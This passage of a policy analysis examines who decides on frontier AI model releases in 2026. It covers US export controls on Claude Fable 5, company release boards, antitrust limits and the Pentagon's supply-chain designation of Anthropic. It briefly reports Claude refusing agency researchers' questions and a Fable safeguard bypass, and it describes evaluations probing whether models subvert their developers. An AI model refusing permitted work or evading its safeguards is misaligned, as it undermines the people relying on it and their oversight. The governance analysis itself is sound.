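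Only Anthropic has given a detailed account of the evidence. It said on the day that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had described a possible way around Fable's safeguards only verbally. It later reported that all eight other models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and two from OpenAI, could reproduce the one software exploit that Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable. If that is right, the exploit was poor evidence that Fable had made attackers more capable. The government might have known of other risks, but it has not said so publicly.

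The restriction ended after Anthropic and the government worked together on a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks dangerous requests. According to Anthropic, the filter stops the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote to the company on 30 June to say it no longer needed a licence. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research. Neither side has said whether these promises were a condition for lifting the controls.

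Lutnick's decision was formally outside the review process. The June order gives Commerce only a consultative role, and the export power comes from a statute that the order does not change. The order also covers models before release, and these models were already in use.

The case shows that the power to stop a model belonged to an official to whom the order had given no decision. This is still true under the August framework, because Commerce could restrict a model on day 31 even if every reviewer were satisfied after 30 days. The case doesn't show that a minister bypassed reviewers who had failed to decide, because the review process did not yet exist and its framework was not due for another seven weeks. The government had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, but no public record shows that anybody asked the testers to approve or reject the release.

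The decision was quick but may have been poorly founded. An official with clear legal authority acted three days after the launch, so there was no deferral. But if Anthropic's tests were sound, a few days of checking would have cast doubt on the finding he acted on. A joint board might have done that checking, since the government's own testers knew the safeguards. It might also have left a dangerous model running while its members argued. The public evidence doesn't show whether the quick decision or the delay would have been worse.

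The government took 18 days to lift the controls, and parts of that period look like a reasoned wait. Anthropic had a specific fault to fix, government researchers tested the repair, and selected American institutions regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. But the government did not publish a date for its decision or the result it required.

### Requests that are hard to refuse

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a less formal process. The company had planned an open launch for 26 June, according to a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners instead. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which took place the next day, 13 days later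 than planned. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026).

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing, because a request from the government stops being voluntary once companies have seen it shut down a competitor's product. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already reached nearly the same conclusion on 26 June. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the August framework a de facto licensing regime. He objects that officials are working in private, and expects rules more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's.

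National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross denies that the administration wants such a regime. He told a conference in August that regulation would strangle the industry and would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it emerged from the approval process. The text of the order supports him. In principle, a developer could also refuse a request and sue if the government retaliated, but a lawsuit would probably take longer than the delay it was meant to prevent.

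Two cases in one month are weak evidence that the system is a licensing regime. Forlini notes that Google also gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, but mentions no restriction on its release. Still, somebody in the government evidently decided when GPT-5.6 could be released to the public, or at least when to stop objecting. No public document identifies that person or the criteria. By contrast, the NPOESS satellite programme had a named committee that kept minutes but could not make the important decisions.

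### The Super Intelligence Force and Congress

On 4 October Trump announced an interagency body called the Super Intelligence Force. A few days earlier he had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. He named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Force as a group of senior officials who will coordinate federal policy, consult companies and the public, and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. Counted from the announcement, that deadline is 1 February 2027.

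As announced, none of these tasks lets the Force approve a model, block one or overrule the NSA director's classification. It could still affect releases if its members agreed on how to use their own departments' powers. In that respect it is like an advisory board whose members are senior enough to carry out its advice. The Force has no published charter to show whether its members must agree unanimously or may act for their agencies.

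Its first visible work concerned the companies' internal arrangements. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), members of the administration's AI task force, probably the same body, met on 3 December with the six companies that had signed the voluntary White House Accord. They set dates for auditors and internal controls. The reported milestones do not include government review of any model.

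Congress was considering stronger options. The Congressional Research Service lists a House bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a discussion draft on transparency and security testing. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, objects to burying AI governance inside the national security apparatus. The Center for American Progress points to an AI Kill Switch Act and recommends that Congress allow the president to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Such a law would give the Fable 5 power a firmer legal basis and also limit it.

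The Democrats' victory in the November elections made legislation more likely but did not settle its form. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the next House speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, while some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions. Bills that have not passed by early January will lapse with the old Congress, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

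### Where Europe puts the decision

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models, through the Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, one day after the American framework was due. It can demand documents, test a model and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

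Each member state has one representative on a separate European Artificial Intelligence Board. The AI Office must consult this board before it evaluates a model, but it doesn't need the board's consent. The Act also requires governments to send representatives who have the relevant powers in their own countries, which is close to what GAO wanted for the NPOESS committee. Because the European board only advises, a representative without instructions might give poor advice but could not delay an enforcement decision by asking for time to consult a minister.

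The Act doesn't require approval before launch, so, as in the United States, a model can go on sale if the government does nothing. Providers must assess serious risks themselves and notify the Commission within two weeks if a model meets the criteria for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training computation exceeds a published threshold. The Commission has no deadline for opening an evaluation, so it could defer one indefinitely without breaking the Act.

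The main advantage over the American arrangement is that the threshold, the powers and the institution responsible are all public. A company that loses access to the market knows who made the decision and can challenge it in court. It is too early to judge whether the Commission will decide well, because by the end of 2026 it had held these powers for only five months.

### Deferral, as far as anyone can see

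By the definition given earlier, the American record contains little clear deferral.

| Question | Date set in advance | What happened | Deferral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the framework | 1 August | Finished on time, according to the government | No, unless officials left the key terms open |
| Roles of NIST and CISA | 1 August, by implication | Still under discussion on 12 August | Probably, but a short one |
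| Treatment of open-weight models | 1 August, by implication | Excluded, with a change under consideration | Partly |
| Restriction of Fable 5 | None | Three days after launch | No |
| Return of Fable 5 | None | 18 days, in stages | Impossible to tell |
| Broad launch of GPT-5.6 | "In the coming weeks" | 13 days after the preview | No sign of it |

The framework is mild evidence against the view that joint bodies always defer decisions. Three departments had to agree and several other offices had to be consulted, yet they reportedly finished within 60 days. A deadline imposed from above seems to have helped, as it did when the Nunn-McCurdy law forced the satellite agencies to choose. However, who does the testing and whether to include open models remained unsettled, and those were the questions on which the agencies' interests were most likely to differ.

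Nobody outside the government can tell whether a member's lack of authority caused any of these delays, because no minutes or instructions are public. An official from CISA might have had to refer each question back to the department, or might have had full authority and been waiting for test results.

Secrecy also makes some cases more likely to become public than others. Customers noticed when Fable 5 disappeared, and OpenAI had to explain why most of them could not use GPT-5.6. A review that dragged on before anyone had announced the model would produce no such public evidence. The developer might launch later than planned and give no reason, especially if it needed the government's goodwill for its next model. The known cases therefore overrepresent abrupt interventions and probably underrepresent slow ones.

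Much of this uncertainty would disappear if, after each covered model's release, the government published the dates when the developer submitted it, the NSA director classified it and the reviewers finished. The tests could stay secret.

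## Release boards inside and between AI companies

In a policy paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said that it and OpenAI had established the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, before any law required one. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers and Microsoft built them into its own products, so each company depended on how carefully the other released them.

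### The Deployment Safety Board

The companies agreed on capability thresholds in advance, and a model that crossed one went to the board before its first release or use in a product. Staff prepared a detailed file on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including through adversarial testing and sometimes third-party evaluations. The board reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of each product that used the model, because some safeguards exist only in the finished product.

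Microsoft did not name the members, give a voting rule or explain what would happen if the two companies disagreed. Former employees and journalists say launches were supposed to have the board's approval, which implies a veto. But without a published charter, outsiders can't confirm the veto or tell whether each member could commit their company.

The best-known complaint about the board comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024. That year, he told The New York Times that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first, and that when the board learned of the tests from reports of Bing acting strangely, it did nothing to prevent a wider launch. In his experience, OpenAI's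 safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down.

Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied at the time that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had approved it. Microsoft had earlier told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models" (*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*). That does not rule out a GPT-4 test there two years later. *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeats the claim that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval.

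Shaw's answer is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's paper, which dates the joint board's processes to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed. Perhaps "predecessor" meant an earlier version of the same board. If the board was still being set up in 2022, people at the two companies may not have agreed on which tests needed its approval.

More evidence came out in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers did not think a new model had to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and found that his account differed from Altman's, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). Musk's lawyer made what looks like the same allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, contending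 that Altman released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. An expert witness on nonprofits, assuming the allegation was true, said a board could not accept such conduct, the Piedmont Exedra reported.

The complaint in these episodes is that people went ahead without asking the board, and that it did nothing when it found out. None of them is a deferral. A board whose approval nobody enforces seldom has to defer anything, because an applicant in a hurry can launch without asking. The board needed control over something the applicant could not launch without, such as the model itself. Fuller mandates for its members wouldn't have solved the problem. OpenAI might have held back each model until the board approved it, but *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a forum post, notes that outsiders did not know how much access Microsoft already had.

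The joint board has probably lapsed or lost its formal role, although the companies may still be using it privately. OpenAI left it out of a February 2025 summary of its safety governance, and neither company mentions it in its current framework. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision to deploy. The framework covers an outside company's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most of OpenAI's models would not meet that test, so Microsoft presumably reviews them under its general AI rules.

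### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI also has a safety committee on its board of directors. In December 2023, the company published a plan under which executives decided whether a model was safe to release and the directors could reverse their decisions, Tong reported for Reuters in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*. The directors formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The committee spent 90 days reviewing the company's procedures, and OpenAI then announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body.

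Its first members under that arrangement were Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist, who chaired it; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Executives would brief them on the safety evaluations of major models. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", including the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

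It is unclear from the wording whether the four could delay a release themselves or needed a vote of all the directors. If they needed the full board, the committee was closer to an advisory board on launches, since the other directors could outvote it. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, attributed the power to the committee and did not mention the full board. OpenAI may have changed the rule or just described it more briefly.

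The attorneys general of Delaware and California clarified the committee's powers in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a social mission as well as profit, under the control of its nonprofit foundation. Both officials could have sued to stop the change, but they agreed not to object in return for commitments. Under Delaware's terms, the committee belongs to the foundation and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board and may attend the commercial board's meetings but is not a member of that board. The commercial directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests when making decisions on safety and security. California's attorney general signed a memorandum with similar provisions.

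The committee has real decision authority, and public officials can complain if OpenAI ignores it. But it is not a joint oversight board, because everyone on it serves a single organisation. Its members vote in their own right and have no ministry or parent company to consult, so the referral problem should hardly arise. Their independence is more doubtful. *OpenAI founds independent body*, from heise online, questioned how a committee made up of the company's own directors could be independent of it. Keeping the chair off the commercial board partly answers this, as does the appointment of Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and government adviser. He joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026 and observes the commercial board without a vote. According to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he said publicly a day after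 joining that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

Little is public about the committee's work. It reviewed the launch criteria and safety results for the o1 model in 2024, and OpenAI released the model. There is no public account of the committee halting or delaying a release. Its role in setting the rules looks smaller than OpenAI first suggested. In 2024 the company promised an integrated safety framework "approved by" the committee. Under the current *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's legal department runs the process for changes and presents material changes to the committee "for oversight". The current framework may not be equivalent to the one promised in 2024, since OpenAI also keeps a separate Preparedness Framework.

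GPT-6.1 Astra would have been an obvious occasion to use the power. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal safety tests. An OpenAI vice-president, Tom Duff Gordon, later told British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough in alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matched what its developers intended. He described shelving the release as the group's decision and did not mention the committee, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. The committee may have ordered the halt, executives may have acted because they expected it to, or it may have had no part. The public evidence doesn't show which of these happened, and each would imply something very different about whether a board with a veto works.

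Other large developers also keep the decision in-house. Under the policy that Anthropic used until February 2026, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release a model, then told the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is a group of outsiders that elects some of the directors. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a company governance body must accept the safety case for a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels before the model can be generally released. Neither arrangement gives a competitor or a government a vote.

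### Six companies, six committees

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extended this internal model to more of the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and an independent committee of its board. The Associated Press described the arrangement as self-policing. No law enforces the accord, though Trump called it morally binding.

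The Accord did not create a joint board. Google's committee cannot vote on an OpenAI model, and the Super Intelligence Force has no seat on any of the six committees. The December dates apply to auditors and internal controls, and set no deadline for release decisions.

Separate committees avoid some of the problems that slowed the satellite programme, because a director can decide at the meeting and no other company has to agree. But each committee must guess what its competitors will do. Suppose that a company loses 2 units from a month of extra testing if its competitor also waits, but 8 if the competitor launches in the meantime, and that it values the avoided harm at 5. It should wait if it expects the other to wait, and launch if it expects the other to launch. If both companies are in this position, both waiting and both launching are stable outcomes, but each company is 3 units better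 off if both wait. Two careful committees could still both launch because neither can rely on the other to wait. A joint board could prevent this by binding both companies to its decision.

Outside evaluators can supply some of the missing trust. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms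 it or Apollo has independent evidence.

OpenAI presented these agreements as meeting its commitments under the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's 12 September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees, which followed a similar pledge from Anthropic. The evaluators can't stop a release, but they could make it harder for a company to keep bad news from its own safety committee. They also give competitors some evidence of how careful the company is being.

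### Rulings and recommendations at Meta

Meta's Oversight Board has issued both binding decisions and non-binding advice since 2020. It reviews what Meta allows on Facebook and Instagram, not AI releases, and its members are lawyers, journalists and other outsiders who represent no organisation. A trust that Meta endowed pays for the board. Meta must comply with the board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up or comes down, unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta must respond to publicly but may reject.

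In June 2023, for example, the board ruled against a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and Meta took it down. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, but Meta declined.

Most of the board's recommendations fare better than that one. In December 2022 the board published 32 recommendations on cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before Meta removed them. Meta accepted 26 in full or in part. The number of acceptances probably overstates the board's influence, since Meta may accept part of a recommendation and leave out the part that mattered. The advice also arrived more than a year after Meta had asked for it.

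The board doesn't settle every question, even when it has binding power to do so. Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021 and referred the case to the board. In May the board upheld the suspension but ruled that an indefinite penalty had no basis in the company's rules. It refused to choose a penalty itself, though that was the main question, and gave Facebook six months to do so. Facebook settled on a two-year suspension a month later. Because the board specified who had to answer, by what date and on what grounds, the case is closer to a reasoned wait than to a deferral.

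Meta can also make changes without the board's approval. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. The board had no vote on either change, and in April the board said Meta had announced them hastily and without following its regular procedure.

AI companies could fairly easily copy the published reasons, the deadline for the company's reply, and the clear line between rulings and advice. The timing would be harder to copy. Meta's board usually hears a case after the company has acted, when restoring a post or taking one down can still correct at least part of the mistake, but ruling that a company should not have published a model's weights would correct nothing. An AI board with this structure would have to rule before the launch, and on whole models instead of a small sample of cases. If the company treated release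 decisions as policy, the board could only advise on the questions that matter most.

### When competitors vote on each other's models

A board of rival developers could bind all of them, but it would risk violating antitrust law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A court could treat a agreement among competitors to hold back their models as a restriction of output, and a vote to block one company's model as a group boycott. Companies that lose a private antitrust case pay three times the damage they caused.

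Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court did not let it argue that competition itself was harmful. A release board would have a better case if it tested models against a published standard than if it claimed that companies were competing too fast.

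Competitors have also used joint work on safety to protect themselves. In 1969 the US government accused the large American carmakers of agreeing to delay the development and installation of pollution controls. They settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal standard. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. These arrangements made products dirtier, whereas a release board would aim to make them safer, but to outsiders both can look like rivals agreeing to go slowly.

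A developer on a release board could delay a rival's model by voting for another round of tests. Steel producers used deferral this way in 1980 against plastic conduit, tubing that protects electrical wires. A private association in the United States publishes the model code for electrical wiring that most local governments use, and its members were due to vote on allowing plastic conduit as an alternative to steel. The steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting, where members voted 394 to 390 to send the proposal back to committee. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused Allied Tube, one of the steel producers, immunity from antitrust liability for this.

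Fear of a lawsuit could also slow the board down. A company's delegate who has to check with a lawyer before each vote on a competitor's model would ask for time even if her formal mandate were complete, like the ministry's delegate who has no instructions. Microsoft and OpenAI had less reason to fear lawsuits because one supplied the other, although they also sold competing products.

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett studied a scheme in which developers stop work on certain models when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. They considered voluntary pauses under public pressure, a formal agreement between developers, a shared auditor and a legal requirement, and noted that antitrust law could be an obstacle. A shared auditor seems to carry less antitrust risk than a vote, because companies would not need to discuss each other's launches, but some risk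 remains because they would still have agreed to obey the auditor.

Existing law offers several kinds of protection, but none was written for this purpose.

| Protection | What it offers | Problem for a release board |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter from the Justice Department | States whether the department currently intends to sue | Does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments |
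| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule-of-reason treatment and, after notification, single instead of triple damages for joint research and production | Excludes most agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | An antitrust defence for companies carrying out a plan that the government sponsors and supervises | Needs a link to national defence and continuous government involvement |
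| New statute | Whatever exemption Congress chooses to grant | Congress would have to pass it, and a broad one could shelter a cartel |

The joint research law would let competitors develop tests together and perhaps run them together. It probably would not protect an agreement to withhold a model until the group approves it, which would be a release board's main work. The Defense Production Act fits better. The government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment, with officials present and the antitrust agencies involved. A release board for models with dangerous cyber capabilities could plausibly qualify, but one concerned with mass persuasion might not.

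Companies can get much of the benefit of cooperation without a vote. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop safety practices, and Meta and Amazon joined later. OpenAI has considered a centre where AI companies would share information about cyber threats. Such exchanges need only modest protection as long as the companies don't share prices, customers or launch dates. In the two-company example, knowing that a competitor's model had failed a test might be enough to make both companies wait.

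An antitrust exemption for binding votes would have to be much narrower than one for "safety". It could limit the board to written technical grounds and a fixed maximum delay, require a public official to confirm each refusal, and bar the applicant's direct competitors from voting while letting them supply evidence and technical staff. These limits would deal with most of the antitrust risk, but they would also remove the mutual commitment that made a board of rivals attractive.

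## Where the acquisition and procurement comparison holds and fails

A board of government agencies would avoid most of the antitrust trouble that a board of rival developers faces. Agencies have also long made joint decisions about expensive technology, mostly in acquisition and procurement. In acquisition, a government commissions a product and pays for its development, as with the NPOESS satellites. In procurement, as the word is used here, it decides whether to buy something that a company already sells. A model release fits neither case well, because the developer builds the model with its own money and offers it to other customers whether or not the government wants it.

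### How a milestone decision works

In US defence acquisition, a milestone is a point at which a programme needs permission to enter its next stage, for example to move from developing a system to producing it. One named official, the milestone decision authority, can let the programme proceed, change it or stop it. Before the decision, the programme assembles evidence such as test results, a cost estimate and a plan for the next stage. Entry criteria set out what it must have achieved by then. Committees may review and debate the evidence, but their agreement alone does not move the programme forward.

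The procedure translates fairly easily to AI. Suppose that a developer wants to move a model from selected partners to the general public.

| Element | Defence programme | Model release |
|---|---|---|
| Named official | Milestone decision authority | An official, or the chair of a board, with the legal power to permit the launch |
| Evidence package | Test results, costs, schedule and plans | Capability tests, attempts to defeat the safeguards, misuse by partners, and a plan for withdrawing access |
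| Entry criteria | For example, a prototype has passed a stated test | For example, the tests cover the exact version due for launch, and the developer has fixed every serious fault that partners reported |
| Proceed | The programme enters the next stage | The developer opens access to the public |
| Change | New cost, schedule or functions | Fewer customers, stronger safeguards or closer monitoring |
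| Stop | The programme ends or pauses | The model stays with partners or comes off the market |

Written entry criteria, like those in FedRAMP's readiness check, would improve on the American reviews of 2026.

A date and a list of evidence do not guarantee a decision, though. The NPOESS agencies were deciding whether to keep the same company in charge of integrating the last two satellites. They commissioned two studies of the alternatives, and neither found a viable one. In 2009, GAO reported that the agencies planned a final study before deciding in June 2010. The White House broke up the programme four months before that date, so it never became clear whether this was a reasoned wait or just another postponement.

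A joint oversight board can copy the procedure of an acquisition review more easily than the acquisition official's power to stop a project. A defence contractor that fails a milestone usually has no other customer to pay for the next stage, whereas an AI developer that fails a release review still has a finished model and people who want to use it. The developer will therefore withhold the model only if a law or binding agreement requires it to.

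### Which lessons survive

| Question | Defence acquisition | Model release | Does a lesson about boards survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the project? | The government | The developer | Mostly not: the board may first see the model when it is nearly finished |
| Who pays? | The agencies | The developer and its investors | No: a release board usually has no budget to withhold |
| Who sets the requirements? | The agencies that will use the product | The developer chooses the features; a board could set limits on risk | Partly: members can still disagree about the limits |
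| Who holds the evidence? | The contractor and the programme office | Mostly the developer | Yes, but the board needs a legal right to see it |
| How long do decisions take? | Months or years | Days or weeks | Yes: members have even less time to consult their principals |
| Who bears the cost of delay? | Largely the agencies | The developer and its customers | Partly: the board feels less pressure to decide |
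| Can anyone undo the approval? | Often, at the price of the money already spent | Largely while the model is hosted, but not after the developer publishes the weights | Only for hosted models |
| Does the product change afterwards? | Usually slowly | Often, through retraining and new tools | Partly: somebody must have authority over updates |

Joint boards for AI releases probably also need members who can commit their principals, and this need may matter more for AI than for acquisition. In the earlier calculation, a board that needed answers from five principals waited nearly five weeks on average. In 2002 the NPOESS agencies expected to launch their first satellite in a little under seven years, so five weeks was less than 2% of the time remaining. The June 2026 executive order allows at most 30 days for reviewing a model, less than the average wait. Slow principals held up the NPOESS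 documents, but under the order the developer could launch while the members were still waiting for instructions.

The comparison fails on control of the budget. On NPOESS, either NOAA or the Defense Department could block a plan by refusing to pay for it. Members of a release board have no equivalent power, so they avoid one of the worst disputes in the satellite programme, but they also lose a way of reaching agreement. An agency might accept a sensor it doesn't need if another agency pays for it, whereas members of a release board can bargain only over conditions such as the number of customers. If one member thinks a model is too dangerous for any customer, the others have little to offer in exchange.

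A release board would still need some money to run its own tests, or it would depend on the developer's tests. On NPOESS, the contractor supplied data comparing its actual costs and progress with the plan, and GAO's auditors could check those data against the programme's estimates. A release board would need similar access even though it would not be the developer's customer.

The members of a release board would also have less reason to hurry than NOAA, which faced a gap in its own weather data if the satellites were late. An agency that reviews somebody else's model may lose nothing from another month of testing, while the developer loses revenue and users lose the benefit of using the model. Pressure to decide would have to come from outside, through a deadline with a default rule or a duty to publish reasons for a delay.

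Experience from public acquisition is least useful after launch. A satellite carries much the same instruments for its whole life, but a developer can retrain a hosted model within weeks or connect it to new tools. If every update went through a full milestone review, the board would have little time for anything else. The European Central Bank's practice of letting managers approve ordinary cases is a better guide for these updates than the procedures of a defence programme.

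### When a government refuses to buy

A government that distrusts a model can decline to buy it. This protects the government's own systems but leaves the model available to everyone else. The Joint Authorization Board's decisions on cloud services had a similar limit. A supply-chain exclusion goes further because it also keeps a supplier's products out of contractors' work for the government. The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, used this power against Anthropic in 2026.

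The dispute was about what the military could do with a model it already had. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In February the company refused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's request to drop these limits, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that draws on Reuters and Al Jazeera. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, notes that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

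On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products. They also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes. The Department of War cancelled its contracts and began removing Claude from its systems. But it required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which the company called a contradiction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

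The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March. The results differed largely because the statutes define a supply-chain risk differently, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. (FASCSA is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.)

| | Title 10, section 3252 | FASCSA: title 41, section 4713 |
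|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force for the department's contracts; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

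The California court called the government's record of its reasons "slim". It also found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The appeals court in Washington asked mainly whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms. The department feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The majority did not require any sign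 that Anthropic meant harm, but the dissenting judge thought that FASCSA required malicious intent, as the other statute does.

Some of this evidence was weaker than it sounds. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

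Supporters of the designation have a reasonable argument about dependence. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. An army can't easily plan around a tool that might refuse an instruction. This supports choosing another supplier, but does not by itself justify barring contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

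The designation is narrower in practice than in the original announcement. Mondaq advises that contractors need not remove Anthropic's products until a department contracting officer tells them to in writing. Legal notes have also used terms inconsistently. An early one, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, reported that the government had issued no formal exclusion order under FASCSA, while later notes call the section 4713 action a "FASCSA order". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat it as an active requirement.

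Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

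None of this gave the Pentagon control over releases. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 to the public three months after the designation, and the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that interrupted the release. But losing a large customer can pressure a developer. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, although no court has confirmed the figure. The company still debuted on Nasdaq on 19 November, Adevărul reported.

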